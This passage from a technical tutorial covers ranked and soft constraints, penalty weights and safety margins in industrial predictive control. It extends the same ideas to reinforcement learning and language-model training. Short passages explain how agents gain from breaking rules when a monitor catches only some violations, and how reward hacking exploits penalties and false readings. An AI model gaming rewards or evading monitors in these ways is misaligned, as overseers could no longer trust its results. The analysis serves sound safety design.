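| Contract ranked first, either unit | 52 t/h | 504 °C | 0 |

The obvious remedy is a heavier weight on temperature. With a weight of w, and a contract for C t/h, the tube exceeds its limit by

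2(C − 50)/(1 + 4w) °C.

A weight of 10 keeps the excess just below 0.1 °C for the 52 t/h contract but allows almost 0.5 °C for a 60 t/h contract. The weight determines how the controller trades degrees against tonnes, so a larger shortfall leads to a larger breach. No finite weight on these squared penalties can express the rule "never overheat the tube for the sake of the contract".

Prett and García made the general objection in 1988, in a passage quoted by Qin and Badgwell: combining several objectives into one "does not allow the designer to reflect the true performance requirements". This slightly overstates the problem, because large enough weights can reproduce any ranking when the list of options is fixed and finite. But a plant's options change with every disturbance, and very large weights cause numerical problems. With five ranks and a thousandfold step between neighbours, the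 weights differ by a factor of a trillion, and a computer working to about 16 significant digits then loses small differences in the lowest rank. Qin and Badgwell also report that engineers found it hard to turn the requirements of a large controller into a consistent set of weights.

Weights are still better than ranking when the goals share a natural unit. If missing the contract costs a known sum per tonne and overheating costs a known sum per degree, the controller can minimise the total cost.

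### Solving one rank at a time

A ranked controller solves a series of optimization problems, starting with the most important limit. It finds the smallest breach of that limit that its flows and valves allow, then adds the result as a constraint. Next, it finds the smallest breach of the second limit that doesn't worsen the first breach, and it continues this way down the list. It optimizes profit last, with whatever freedom remains.

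For the heater, with v₁ as the breach of the temperature limit and v₂ as the contract shortfall, the steps are:

1. Minimise v₁. The answer is 0, and any feed up to 50 t/h achieves it.
2. Minimise v₂ while keeping v₁ at 0. The answer is 2, which only a feed of 50 t/h achieves.
3. Maximise 10F while keeping v₁ at 0 and v₂ at 2. Only 50 t/h is left.

With a contract for 45 t/h, the second step would allow any feed from 45 to 50 t/h, and the third would set the feed to 50. The units no longer matter, because the controller never adds degrees to tonnes.

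The controller freezes the result it achieved, which may be worse than the limit. Suppose a burner fault heats the tube by an extra 50 °C and the pump can't run below 30 t/h, so the tube is at 510 °C even at the lowest feed. The first step returns a breach of 10 °C, and no later step may increase it.

The commercial products applied this ranking at different points in the calculation. Setpoint's IDCOM-M first brought the outputs as close as possible to their desired values at one chosen future moment. If any freedom remained, it solved a separate problem to move the inputs towards their ideal values. Adersa's HIECON was nearly identical. It fixed the predicted path of the outputs before optimising the inputs, so that the inputs could not disturb that path. Solving two problems takes more computation than solving one, so the controller limited the work by planning only one move for each input.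 Both products also let engineers rank the hard limits. *Industrial Model Predictive Control* (Badgwell and Qin, 2002) describes how HIECON drops low-priority limits until the problem has a solution.

Dropping a limit is different from violating it by the smallest possible amount. If HIECON dropped the contract limit and its next objective was to return the feed to an ideal 40 t/h, the plant would process 40 t/h even though it could have processed 50.

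DMC-plus applies the ranking when it computes steady-state targets, by solving a sequence of linear or quadratic programs. It also ranks the inputs, so that any remaining degrees of freedom go to the most important inputs first. It then uses a single weighted objective to compute the moves that take the plant to those targets. After the change of fuel, the ranking would set the heater's feed target at 50 t/h, but the weights would determine how fast the feed came down and therefore how long the tube stayed too hot.

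### Arguments against a strict order

A controller with strictly ranked goals will give up any amount of a lower goal for any gain in a higher one. Suppose a plant's top-ranked goal is to keep the cooling water it returns to a river at or below 30 °C, and the water is at 30.1 °C. If each t/h of feed warms the water by 0.005 °C, the controller cuts the feed by 20 t/h to remove the extra 0.1 °C. At $10 a tonne, that costs $200 an hour, and the thermometer may not be accurate to a tenth of a degree.

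The usual fix is to add a tolerance within which the controller treats differences in the higher goal as ties. *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (Tercan and Prabhu, 2024) distinguishes two forms. A threshold is an absolute requirement, such as arriving within 30 minutes. A slack is relative to the best achievable result, such as arriving at most 20% later than the fastest route would allow. Unlike a threshold, which may be unreachable, a slack can always be met, but it may permit a poor result when the best achievable one is already poor.

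The controller will use up any tolerance the engineer allows on a higher-ranked limit to get closer to its lower-ranked goals. With a tolerance of 0.5 °C on the tube temperature and the contract still unmet, it raises the feed to 50.25 t/h and holds the tube at 500.5 °C for as long as the conflict lasts. If 500 °C is the real limit, the engineer has to set the controller's limit at 499.5 °C.

Engineers can also relax the strict ranking by grouping variables. DMC-plus lets them give several controlled variables the same rank, so that the controller spreads an unavoidable error across them. Weights and units matter again within a group, so grouping works best for similar quantities, such as the temperatures of several tubes in one furnace.

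A faulty sensor at the top of the ranking is harder to deal with. Suppose the heater's thermometer sticks at 502 °C. The ranked controller then keeps cutting the feed until it reaches the pump's minimum, because the contract ranks lower and has no influence. With equal squared penalties in Celsius, the growing contract shortfall would stop the cuts at 48 t/h. Trading the temperature limit against the contract in this way limits the damage from a false reading, but it also lets the tube overheat when the reading is true.

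If the thermometer reads 5 °C low, ranking doesn't help. The controller then meets every limit on the screen, including the contract, while the tube runs too hot. Ranking protects only the measured value, so top-ranked variables need the best measurements. Taking the median of three independent thermometers would deal with either fault. Keeping the top rank short also helps, since each variable in it adds an instrument whose readings can override everything ranked below it.

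### Reinforcement learning with ranked rewards

Designers of reinforcement-learning agents usually add their goals together into one reward, and they face the same difficulty as the control engineers. *LPPG-RL* (2025) describes practitioners who set extreme weights by hand, which makes training inefficient and still doesn't guarantee that the higher priorities are met. Lexicographic reinforcement learning keeps the rewards separate and ranks them. The agent maximises the first reward, then uses the second only to choose among policies that are equally good on the first, and so on.

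*Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse, Hammond and colleagues, 2022) presents two families of such methods. In the value-based family, the agent learns to estimate, separately for each reward, the total it can expect after each action. At every step it discards the actions whose estimate for the first reward is more than a tolerance τ below the best, then filters the rest by their estimate for the second. Suppose three actions have expected safety scores of 0, −0.02 and −1, and expected task rewards of 2, 9 and 20. With τ = 0.05, the agent keeps the first two actions and picks the second, which has the higher task reward. With τ = 0.01, it keeps only the first.

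This is close to what a ranked plant controller does. The agent recomputes the order at each action, but from learned estimates that may be wrong. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) uses the same kind of filter for an agent that must follow norms. That agent first minimises expected violations and considers the task reward last.

Skalse's group proved that the value-based method reaches the correct ranked policy if, among other conditions, the tolerance τ is smaller than the smallest gap between the values of any two actions. Designers generally can't know that gap in advance. For larger tolerances, the group proved only that the eventual loss on the top reward is at most τ/(1 − γ), where γ is the factor by which the agent discounts each later step. With γ = 0.99, a tolerance of 0.05 per decision can add up to a loss of 5.

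The policy-based methods adjust the agent's behaviour directly, improving the second reward only while the first stays near the level already reached. In these methods the ranking applies only during training, and the finished network does not check its actions against it.

Skalse and colleagues compared both families with other safe-learning methods in three simulated tasks, with ten runs of each. In a task that rewarded keeping a pole raised but penalised leaving a safe area, the value-based agent earned the most reward of the safer methods. In a grid with unsafe squares, where one move in ten went in a random direction, the same agent was the safest but earned no reward. A strict ranking would favour avoiding the goal if every route carried some risk, though poor learning could also explain the result. The policy-based agents earned the most reward in the grid and were about as safe as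 two of the rival methods.

The third task was to drive a car through a busy intersection. No method learned to collide noticeably less often than a random driver, but the agents with ranked goals still got better at reaching their destination. Skalse and colleagues call this failing gracefully. A safety engineer has reason to be concerned, because a ranking lets the agent pursue the lower goal freely once it can't find a way to improve the higher one. A plant would need a separate rule that stops production when a top-ranked limit stays broken.

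Tolerances cause a further problem for value-based agents. Suppose an agent needs 10 points on its first goal and has already collected 9. An ordinary value estimate counts only future points, not the 9 already collected, so the agent may keep pursuing the first goal when it could have turned to the second. According to Tercan and Prabhu, the equation that ordinary Q-learning relies on doesn't hold for thresholded rankings. They found that existing variants fail on a common kind of task, in which the agent's first priority is to reach a goal and its second is to take a good route. They propose adjusting the policy directly, in a direction that improves the most important unmet goal without harming those ranked above it.

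Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested ranking against weighting in *LexiSafe*, using simulated driving and agents that learned only from recorded data. Their method trains an agent in stages, for example first to reduce crashes, then to reduce speeding, then to increase reward. It met both safety limits whether crashes or speeding came first. They also trained agents on a single weighted sum, with crashes weighted from 10 to 5,000 times as heavily as speeding. None of these weights gave a satisfactory policy, and raising the weight on crashes did not reliably reduce them.

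The comparison favours ranking but doesn't isolate its effect. In its last stage, LexiSafe also subtracts the safety costs from the reward, using weights that rise automatically while a cost is above its limit. Some of the benefit may come from this form of constrained training. On two sets of robot-control tasks, 12 in total, each with a single safety cost, LexiSafe stayed within the limit every time, averaging 65% of the allowed cost on one set and 50% on the other. A more cautious method averaged 14% and 1% but earned much less reward.

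### Ranking the scores of a language model

Developers often train language models on a main score, such as whether an answer is correct, and on less important ones, such as whether it is short. GDPO is a training method that compares outputs within a group, much like the crystal generator's training method. It rescales each score to the same spread within the group before adding the scores.

The rescaling changes the units, much as Fahrenheit did for the heater, and *CONCUR* (Leng, Si and colleagues, 2026) shows how this can reverse the priorities. If four of eight answers are correct and four are wrong, each wrong answer gets a total of −1.87. If all eight are correct and one has a length score just 0.01 lower than the others, the rescaling magnifies that difference and the answer gets −2.47. A correct answer with a trivial fault in length therefore gets a larger penalty than a wrong answer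 in the other group.

CONCUR adjusts the secondary scores before adding them, changing them only as much as needed to ensure that no answer with a higher main score gets a lower secondary one. If two answers are in the wrong order, it gives both the average of their secondary scores. Its default form also gives equal secondary scores to all answers with a perfect main score. Leng and colleagues trained three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters on mathematics, code, instruction-following and writing. The default form scored 4.4 to 5.7 points higher than GDPO on average across 15 benchmarks. Removing the secondary scores raised mathematics results by more than 7 points but lowered writing results by more than 4, so they were worth keeping as a lower priority.

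The computation enforces the order among the training scores but can't guarantee that the trained model will follow it. Leng and colleagues also acknowledge the standard objection to strict ranking, that their rule is wrong when a designer would let a lesser score outweigh a small difference in the main one. For writing, the main score comes from a judge model, so any bias in the judge now governs the lesser scores too. The gains in writing were smaller when a different judge graded the answers.

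*EvoIdeator* (2026) trains a model to propose scientific ideas using a reward it calls lexicographic, but the printed formula doesn't always put primary criteria ahead of secondary ones. It checks each idea against five primary and four secondary criteria, worth one point each. An idea that meets at least four primary criteria earns only its primary points, while any other idea earns both its primary and secondary points. An idea that meets all five primary criteria therefore scores 5, while one that meets only three of them and all four secondary criteria scores 7. A model trained on this formula could gain by failing primary criteria. Giving five points for each primary criterion and one for each secondary criterion would have ranked them correctly, because all four secondary criteria together would be worth less than one primary criterion.

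Other methods teach the order by example. *SPA* (2025) builds pairs of better and worse answers, ranked by harmlessness first and helpfulness second, and fine-tunes a model on them. Strict ranking would guarantee that harmlessness is never traded for helpfulness, but fine-tuning on pairs only approximates it. Stating a priority also seems to help reward models. *RewardAnything* (2025) tested one that grades answers by a written principle. On hard cases, where the correct answer may be less elaborate, the model did notably worse when the principle gave length and accuracy equal importance.

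### OpenAI's chain of command

AI developers also publish rankings in the documents that describe how their models should behave. The 27 October version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) lists three company goals: to deploy models that empower developers and users, to prevent serious harm, and to protect OpenAI from legal and reputational damage. It handles conflicts through a chain of command. In an earlier version, according to Maginative's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec to Better Balance User Freedom with Safety Guardrails*, OpenAI's own rules came first, then developers' instructions, then users'.

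This order ranks instructions by who gave them, whereas a plant controller ranks measured quantities. The model also isn't meant to optimise the company's goals one after another. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI explains that benefiting humanity is the company's goal and that it doesn't want its models to pursue that goal autonomously.

The model learns the chain of command through training, and no solver works through the ranks before the model answers. The model has to identify who wrote an instruction and whether two instructions conflict. An error in either task resembles a faulty sensor on a top-ranked limit. For example, if the model mistakes a user's text for a developer's instruction, that text gains the developer's authority.

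OpenAI acknowledged in the October 2025 version that its production models "do not yet fully reflect" the document. Maginative reported that the company had begun to test how well the models adhere to it. Such tests are informative only when instructions from different levels conflict, because a model that ignored rank entirely would pass whenever the instructions agreed.

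## Soft limits and safety margins

Ranking the constraints determines which limit a controller gives up first. Engineers must also decide how heavily to penalize the controller for crossing a limit and how far inside the limit the plant should normally run. Both decisions depend on how much more the plant would earn by running one degree hotter.

### Why most limits on outputs are soft

A hard limit is one that no plan may break, such as a valve's fully open position. A soft limit is one that the controller may break at a stated penalty. Zeilinger, Morari and Jones (2014), in *Soft Constrained Model Predictive Control with Robust Stability Guarantees*, treat limits set by the equipment or by safe operation as hard. Limits that only express a desired specification can be soft, since a plant can often tolerate a short breach of them. To soften the heater's limit, an engineer adds a slack variable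 s:

400 + 2F ≤ 500 + s, with s ≥ 0.

The slack is how far a variable goes past its limit, and the controller subtracts a penalty for it from the profit. With an upper limit of 500 °C, the slack is zero at 498 °C, so there is no penalty. At 503 °C, the slack is 3 °C.

Without slack, even a brief breach can make the problem unsolvable. Suppose a change of fuel puts the tube at 504 °C, and the controller can cut the feed by at most 0.5 t/h each minute, with each such cut cooling the tube by 1 °C. If the temperature must be at or below 500 °C at every future minute, no plan meets the requirement, although the tube could be back at its limit in four minutes. With slack, the controller finds that four-minute plan, which breaches the limit by 3, 2 and 1 °C in the first three minutes. Some controllers instead ignore the limit for the early part of the plan. Zeilinger and colleagues warn that this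 can cause large breaches whose size engineers cannot tune.

Hard limits can also make a controller unstable, so that its moves grow instead of dying out. The danger lies in outputs that first respond in the wrong direction. Cold water pumped into a boiler drum, for example, collapses steam bubbles, so the level drops before it rises. Take an invented output that a disturbance has pushed 1 unit above its limit. One minute after each move of a valve,

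excess = 1 − (new valve position) + 2 × (previous valve position),

with positions measured from the valve's normal opening. Moving the valve to −1 and leaving it there removes the excess for good, but raises it to 2 for the first minute. A hard limit forbids that minute.

| Minute | Valve under a hard limit | Excess | Valve under a soft limit | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 2 |
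| 2 | 3 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| 3 | 7 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| 4 | 15 | 0 | −1 | 0 |

Under the hard limit, the controller opens the valve further each minute until the valve reaches its stop, after which no plan can satisfy the limit. Qin and Badgwell give this kind of instability as a reason to use hard output limits with care. Only three of the products they surveyed offered hard output limits when calculating moves, while all but one enforced soft ones. The exception, DMC-plus, approximated a soft limit by placing a setpoint on it, with a weight that became significant only when the output came close to the limit.

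Softening a limit doesn't guarantee stability either. The usual stability proof shows that the objective value of the controller's plan falls from one cycle to the next, and according to Zeilinger and colleagues, slack penalties can invalidate that proof. A very heavy penalty can also make the controller behave as if the limit were still hard. In the valve example, it would again open the valve to avoid a one-minute breach.

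### The price of one degree

Each extra degree of heater tube temperature allows another half tonne of feed an hour, worth $5, which is the shadow price of the temperature limit. A breach of v degrees therefore earns 5v dollars an hour, and the controller's objective subtracts the penalty from that.

With a quadratic penalty, the common choice in industry, the controller maximises 5v − ρv². The slope of this expression is 5 − 2ρv, which is zero at

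v = 5/(2ρ).

Raising ρ shrinks the breach but never removes it. The first hundredth of a degree above the limit earns money at $5 a degree, while its squared penalty is almost zero. The tube therefore runs permanently above its limit, even with a perfect model and an accurate thermometer.

With a linear penalty, the controller maximises 5v − wv, or (5 − w)v. It stops at 500 °C if w is above 5, because every breach then loses money. If w is below 5, each further degree makes money, so the controller raises the feed until it reaches another limit. If that limit is the pump's capacity of 60 t/h, the tube reaches 520 °C.

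If the product margin rises from $10 to $12 a tonne, each degree is worth $6, and a weight of 5.5 is no longer enough. The objective improves by 50 cents for each degree of overheating, so the controller heats the tube to 520 °C for a net gain of $10 an hour.

| Hourly penalty for a breach of v °C | Breach at $10 a tonne | Breach at $12 a tonne |
|---|---|---|
| v² | 2.5 °C | 3 °C |
| 10v² | 0.25 °C | 0.3 °C |
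| 5.5v | 0 | 20 °C |
| 7v | 0 | 0 |
| 5.5v + v² | 0 | 0.25 °C |

Adding a quadratic term to the linear one, as Zeilinger and colleagues do, limits the damage when the weight turns out too low.

Engineers call a penalty exact if it gives the same solution as the hard limit whenever the hard limit can be met. Recent studies credit the exact-penalty result for MPC to Kerrigan and Maciejowski's *Soft Constraints and Exact Penalty Functions in Model Predictive Control* (2000). According to *Inverse Optimal Control with Constraint Relaxation* (2025), a linear penalty keeps the hard-limit optimum among the solutions if its weight is at least equal to the Lagrange multiplier. In practice the weight should be higher, because at a weight of exactly 5 the heater's controller would score 500 and 520 °C equally.

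The weight must also exceed every shadow price the limit will ever have, and that price depends on the plant as well as the market. If the fuel heated the tube by only 1.5 °C per tonne, one more degree would allow another two thirds of a tonne, worth $6.67.

Penalizing limit violations too heavily can harm the plant's dynamic behaviour, as Wills and Heath show with an example of a large linear penalty in *An Exterior/Interior-point Approach to Infeasibility in Model Predictive Control*. They propose first checking whether the limits can be met, then solving a control problem that uses the answer. *A model predictive control framework with robust stability guarantees under unbounded disturbances* (2022) reports that large quadratic penalties can make existing soft-constrained controllers less stable. According to *On the Effect of Constraint Softening on the Stability and Performance*, engineers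 usually choose the degree of softening by trial and error.

A simple safeguard is to cap the slack, the amount by which the controller may exceed a soft limit. *GP–RL–MPC* (2026), for example, sets a soft limit of 2.4 moles per litre on a product's concentration and a hard limit a fixed distance above it. With a cap of 5 °C, the heater controller whose penalty is too low would stop at 505 °C instead of 520 °C. However, the cap applies to the model's predictions, and *GP–RL–MPC* notes that neither soft limits nor penalties on predictions that omit disturbances guarantee anything about the plant when disturbances occur.

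### How large a margin to keep

Even a controller that never plans a breach will have some, because the temperature fluctuates around its target. Suppose the tube's temperature follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 3 °C, and the owner accepts more than 500 °C for 2.5% of the time, or 36 minutes a day. In a bell curve, 2.5% of values lie more than 1.96 standard deviations above the average, so

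safety margin = 1.96 × 3 °C ≈ 5.9 °C.

The target becomes 494.1 °C, and at $5 per degree the 5.9 °C margin costs about $29 an hour. If better control cuts the standard deviation to 1 °C, the margin shrinks to 2 °C and costs $10 an hour, which saves the plant about $20 an hour.

The calculation depends heavily on assuming a normal distribution. If the engineer knows only the standard deviation, not the distribution's shape, the guaranteed margin is √39 (about 6.2) standard deviations, or 18.7 °C, which costs $94 an hour.

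The required margin also depends on the number of limits. With ten independent limits, each exceeded 2.5% of the time, at least one is exceeded 22% of the time. Reducing that to 2.5% requires each limit to be exceeded only about 0.25% of the time, which raises the heater's margin to 8.4 °C.

A soft limit can also use up the margin. If the engineer puts a soft limit at 494.1 °C with the penalty v², the controller settles 2.5 °C above it, and the tube exceeds 500 °C 13% of the time.

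These margins allow only for random variation. If the thermometer reads 5 °C low and the controller holds the reading at an average of 494.1 °C, the true average is 499.1 °C, only 0.9 °C below the limit. That gap is 0.29 standard deviations, so the tube is above the limit about 38% of the time.

| Standard deviation | Margin | Cost | Time above 500 °C, accurate sensor | Time above 500 °C, sensor 5 °C low |
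|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 °C | 5.9 °C | $29 an hour | 2.5% | 38% |
| 1 °C | 2.0 °C | $10 an hour | 2.5% | 99.9% |

The better controller does worse here because the wide margin previously kept for noise also covered most of the sensor's error. Widening the margin to cover a 5 °C error would cost another $25 an hour, or $219,000 for a year of continuous running. Checking the thermometer or buying two more would probably be much cheaper.

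### Fixed penalties in a reward

Designers of reinforcement-learning agents often subtract a fixed penalty from the reward for each violation, and the arithmetic is the same as for the heater. An agent that earns 10 for finishing a task and loses 3 for each rule it breaks still gains if it has to break as many as three rules to finish. If a monitor detects only half the violations, the average penalty per violation falls to 1.5, and the agent gains on average even if it has to break six.

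The shadow price at the limit can also understate the gain from a larger violation. Suppose that at 520 °C the heater could make a different product and earn an extra $200 an hour. A linear weight of 5.5 exceeds the shadow price of the first degree, but 20 °C of overheating would earn $300 an hour and incur a penalty of only $110. *Beyond Distribution Matching* (2026), which proves an exact-penalty result for fine-tuning language models, therefore requires the price to hold for every setting of the model's parameters. Designers can rarely check this for a large network, and a reward hack is often this kind of large, high-reward violation.

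*Should Service Requirements Be Scalarized or Constrained When Minimizing Costs?* (Chen, Mohorčič and colleagues, 2026) measured a shadow price in simulated buildings. MPC controllers ran the heating and ventilation to minimise a score that combined discomfort (weight 0.6), energy cost (0.2) and carbon emissions (0.2). The study compared a hard limit on comfort with linear penalties, using the same model and solver. When no action could keep every zone comfortable, the controller with the hard limit minimised discomfort first and cost second.

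| Penalty weight | Score on 30 training scenarios, against the hard limit | Score on 48 unseen buildings, against the hard limit |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Same | Same |
| 10,000 | 0.2% better | 3.9% worse |
| 3,000 | 7.5% worse | 379% worse |
| 1,000 | 17 times as bad | 57 times as bad |

Lowering the weight from 10,000 to 3,000 saved 0.15 units of weighted energy and carbon for each unit of comfort lost. The score weights that unit of comfort at 0.6, about four times as much, so the comfort was worth keeping. But the tradeoff varied by building. The weight that did best in training led to an 11.6% loss in Phoenix and none in Atlanta. A designer who tunes a penalty on one set of cases should expect similar variation on others.

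The study also shows that a penalty would have been the better choice if the score had given comfort a weight below 0.15 per unit. Meeting the limit exactly would then have been wasteful, and a suitable penalty beat the hard limit by up to 28%. All the results come from one simulator and controllers that planned a single step ahead.

Liebeskind, Bhend and colleagues (2026), in *Comfort as a Constraint or as a Cost in Reinforcement Learning*, found a similar threshold in a simulated house with a heat pump. They gave MPC and two reinforcement-learning methods the same objective, energy plus a weighted comfort violation, at twelve weights from 0.02 to 2. At the lowest weights, the best policy was to leave the heating off. MPC began to heat only when the weight reached somewhere between 0.07 and 0.11. Beyond about 0.4, raising the weight brought little benefit, and the energy needed to avoid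 one more degree-hour of discomfort eventually rose about a hundredfold. Few designers map this range; Liebeskind and colleagues cite a review of 79 building-control studies that found 68 reward structures with weights chosen by trial.

### Limits on an average

A constrained Markov decision process makes the requirement a separate condition instead of part of the reward. The agent maximises its expected total reward while keeping the expected total of some other quantity, such as degrees of overheating, at or below a limit d. This avoids choosing a weight, but the condition applies only to an average. A policy that overheats the tube by 20 °C in one hour out of twenty meets a limit of 1 °C on average.

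In *A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering*, Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues (2025) call this statistical safety and distinguish it from hard safety, which must hold at every step. They also distinguish the safety of the finished policy from safety during training, when the agent is still exploring. Chemical plants typically need hard safety both during and after training, while the standard methods mostly offer statistical safety for the finished policy.

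The usual way to solve such a problem is to let the penalty weight adapt. The agent trains on reward minus λ times the cost, and after each round the program updates the multiplier:

new λ = max(0, old λ + η × (average cost − d)).

In the heater, let d be 1 °C and η be 0.1, and suppose the agent always finds the best feed for the current λ. When λ is below 5, it runs the pump at full capacity and overheats the tube by 20 °C, which raises λ by 1.9. When λ is above 5, it stays at 500 °C, and λ falls by 0.1 a round. The agent therefore overheats the tube in one round out of twenty, and the overheating averages exactly 1 °C a round. If the product margin rises to $12 a tonne, λ climbs to around 6 without retuning.

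Real agents change more gradually, but the multiplier still tends to overshoot. It keeps rising while the average is above d, so it reaches its highest value just as the violations end. The update uses only the accumulated error, which is the integral part of a PID rule. In 2020 Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel added the other two parts. The proportional part responds to the present violation and disappears with it, and the derivative part responds to how fast violations are growing. These additions damp the swings, but the requirement still applies to the average.

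An adaptive multiplier can't settle if the requirement is impossible to meet. Liebeskind and colleagues set the limit d to zero for their heat pump, although some runs began outside the comfort band and the house had no cooling. The cost could never be negative, so the multiplier could only rise. It reached its cap of 100 in all ten runs and in effect became a fixed weight, but violations remained. Compared with agents trained at a fixed weight of 2, the adaptive ones used 30% and 33% more energy and had 11% and 43% less discomfort. A positive d would have let the multiplier settle but would have changed the requirement.

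Chen and colleagues compared three ways of handling comfort using proximal policy optimisation, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. The first agent had a fixed penalty and the second had an adaptive multiplier. The third had a projection that replaced each action with the nearest one that a model predicted would keep the room comfortable. The figures are losses per step in thousandths, averaged over three runs early in training and two runs at the end.

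| Treatment | Total loss after 50,000 steps | Comfort loss | Total loss after 3 million steps | Comfort loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed penalty | 92.3 | 21.9 | 47.1 | 21.2 |
| Adaptive multiplier | 93.2 | 21.3 | 28.0 | 1.6 |
| Projection | 61.4 | 0.14 | 57.2 | 0.13 |

The fixed penalty was four times the shadow price, high enough that the best policy would have kept the rooms comfortable, but the agent never learned that policy. Chen and colleagues suspect the signal was too weak because all zones of a building shared a single reward. The multiplier, by contrast, kept growing until the agent responded, and ended between 50 and 61.

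Projection kept the rooms comfortable from the start, which matters when training happens on real equipment. Its energy use later worsened, and Chen and colleagues could not identify why. The hard-limited MPC scored 0.012 on the hidden test buildings of a public competition, while the best learned policy scored 0.035 (lower is better). MPC kept an up-to-date model of each building and could apply the limit directly at every step.

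### Margins for learned reactor controllers

A chance constraint comes closer to what a plant needs. For example, it can require the tube to stay at or below 500 °C with a probability of at least 97.5%, which is the condition used to calculate the 5.9 °C margin. The margin is harder to calculate for a learned controller because the spread of temperatures depends on the policy, and the policy depends on the margin it was trained with. The designer therefore has to find the policy and the margin together.

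Bloor and colleagues describe several ways to keep a learned controller within its limits in chemical processes. Petsagkourakis and colleagues simulate the policy many times, count how often it breaks any limit, and adjust the margins with a search method suited to trials that take a lot of computation. They aim for a high probability that all the limits hold at once, because if each of ten limits has a 2.5% chance of being broken, the chance of breaking at least one could be as high as 25%. Mowbray and colleagues fit a model that also estimates its own uncertainty, and widen the margin where the uncertainty is large. Pan and colleagues train the agent to predict the largest future violation after each action, then rule out actions whose prediction plus a margin exceeds the limit.

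These margins are only as reliable as the simulations used to set them. If the simulated reactor runs 5 °C cooler than the real one, every simulated batch contains that error, so running more batches won't reveal it. The model's estimate of its own uncertainty can also miss the error, as it can with learned simulators.

Penalties alone can fail to keep a controller within its limits on a realistic reactor. In *Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control*, Brandner and Lucia (2025) simulated a polymerisation reactor with several safety and quality limits and penalised violations heavily. They trained 288 agents to control the reactor's flows and temperatures directly, using 96 combinations of training settings for each of three objectives. Only 58 agents finished all 50 test batches within the five hours allowed, and only two of those broke limits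 in less than 5% of the states they visited. The best agent broke them in 1.54% of states and was slower than a hand-tuned recipe.

Brandner and Lucia also trained agents that could only set the 14 numbers in an operating recipe, such as how quickly to increase the feed and what temperature to hold. Ordinary PID loops then carried out the recipe. The best agents for each objective finished more than an hour sooner than the hand-tuned recipe, on average, and broke no limits in the 50 batches. Both groups of agents were penalized heavily for violations, so the difference probably came from restricting what the agent could do. With only 50 batches, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 6%, and Brandner and Lucia had not yet tried the method on a real reactor.

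### Ceilings on reward-model scores

Adaptive multipliers can also limit how far training raises a reward model's score. In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (2023), Moskovitz and colleagues trained a small dialogue model on a combination of two automatic scores. Past a certain point, raising either score lowered a separate measure of quality, as the over-optimisation curves would predict. They capped each score at that point and used adaptive multipliers to set the weights. Once a score reaches its cap, the dialogue model gains nothing by raising it further but can still improve the other.

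The turning points depended on how strongly the two scores were correlated. If both scores favour long answers, for instance, training on one also raises the other, and ceilings found separately may be too high for the pair. Moskovitz and colleagues also developed a way to search for the ceilings during a single training run. Either way, the designer needs a separate measure of quality to find them. A ceiling is a safety margin against the reward model's error, and it has to be measured again if the model or the kind of answer changes.

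*Safe RLHF*, a 2024 paper by Dai and colleagues, puts the limit on harm instead. One model scores how helpful an answer is, another scores how harmful it is, and a multiplier raises the penalty for harm while average harm is above its limit. The average can stay within the limit despite rare failures. If harmless answers score below zero, 99 answers at −0.1 and one at +9 average −0.009, which satisfies a limit of zero.

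A cap on reward doesn't control how the agent reaches it. Prakash and colleagues capped their crystal generator's reward, which limited how much the policy could gain from each false reading, but false readings were still the easiest way to earn the full reward.

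## Operator limits, overrides and independent shutdown

Engineers choose a controller's limits, penalties and margins before it goes into service. The operators on shift can then change many of these settings, overrule individual moves or switch the controller off. Plants allow this partly because operators know about things that no instrument measures, such as a pump that has started to sound wrong. Elnawawi and colleagues explain that industrial MPC sits above the simple valve loops so that operators can turn it off if it behaves erratically and keep the plant running.

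### What operators can do

| Operator's action | What the controller must do |
|---|---|
| Change a limit | Recompute its targets and, if the plant is now outside the new limit, bring it back at a permitted speed |
| Drop a controlled variable | Stop acting on it and replan for the others |
| Take over a valve loop | Stop sending it setpoints, keep reading it, and treat its movements as a disturbance |
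| Switch the controller off | Leave each valve loop holding its present value |

*Model Predictive Control in Industry*, by Forbes, Patwardhan and colleagues, warns that dropping a variable may cause a large controller to make unexpected moves as it re-optimises with the variables that remain. The moves may be correct, but an operator surprised by them may well switch the whole controller off.

Each change of control should also be smooth. Suppose an operator runs the heater by hand with a feed of 44 t/h and then switches the controller back on. The controller should start from 44 t/h, recalculate its bias from the present reading, and raise the feed by at most 0.5 t/h a minute. If it resumed from its last plan, the feed would jump straight to 50 t/h instead of taking at least twelve minutes to get there.

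A PID loop has a similar problem because it accumulates error. Suppose an operator holds a valve at 60% by hand while the flow stays 2 t/h below the loop's setpoint. If that gap adds one percentage point to the loop's output every minute, the valve will jump to at least 90% when the loop takes control 30 minutes later. To prevent the jump, engineers use bumpless transfer, in which the idle loop keeps adjusting its accumulated term so that its calculated output matches the valve's actual position.

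A smooth handover can still leave the plant with no safety margin. If the operator switches off the heater's controller when the feed is 50 t/h, the tube is exactly at its temperature limit, and the flow loop will hold the feed there whatever happens to the temperature. A change of fuel that adds 8 °C would put the tube at 508 °C until somebody noticed. One remedy is for the controller to cut the feed to 47 t/h before it switches off, which leaves a 6 °C margin. Another is a simple backup loop that lowers the feed when the tube gets too hot.

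### The cracker whose optimiser had no freedom left

*Switching off*, by the control engineer Boder, describes a call to a refinery whose optimiser had been off for quite a while. The optimiser was meant to coordinate several controllers on a catalytic cracker, including those for the reactor, the regenerator and some distillation columns. Boder found that over time the operators had narrowed most of the limits on flows, temperatures and pressures, and many of those on product quality and equipment. Nearly all the controllers were at a limit, so the optimiser had nothing left to adjust.

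Boder calls this narrowing, or clamping, the most common problem with such controllers. It usually builds up through small decisions that made sense at the time. An operator tightens a limit because an instrument is unreliable or equipment is under repair. Conditions may take days or weeks to return to normal, and by then nobody remembers to restore the limit. If operators lowered the heater's temperature limit to 490 °C during a burner repair and forgot to restore it, the plant would lose 5 t/h of feed, or $8,400 a week.

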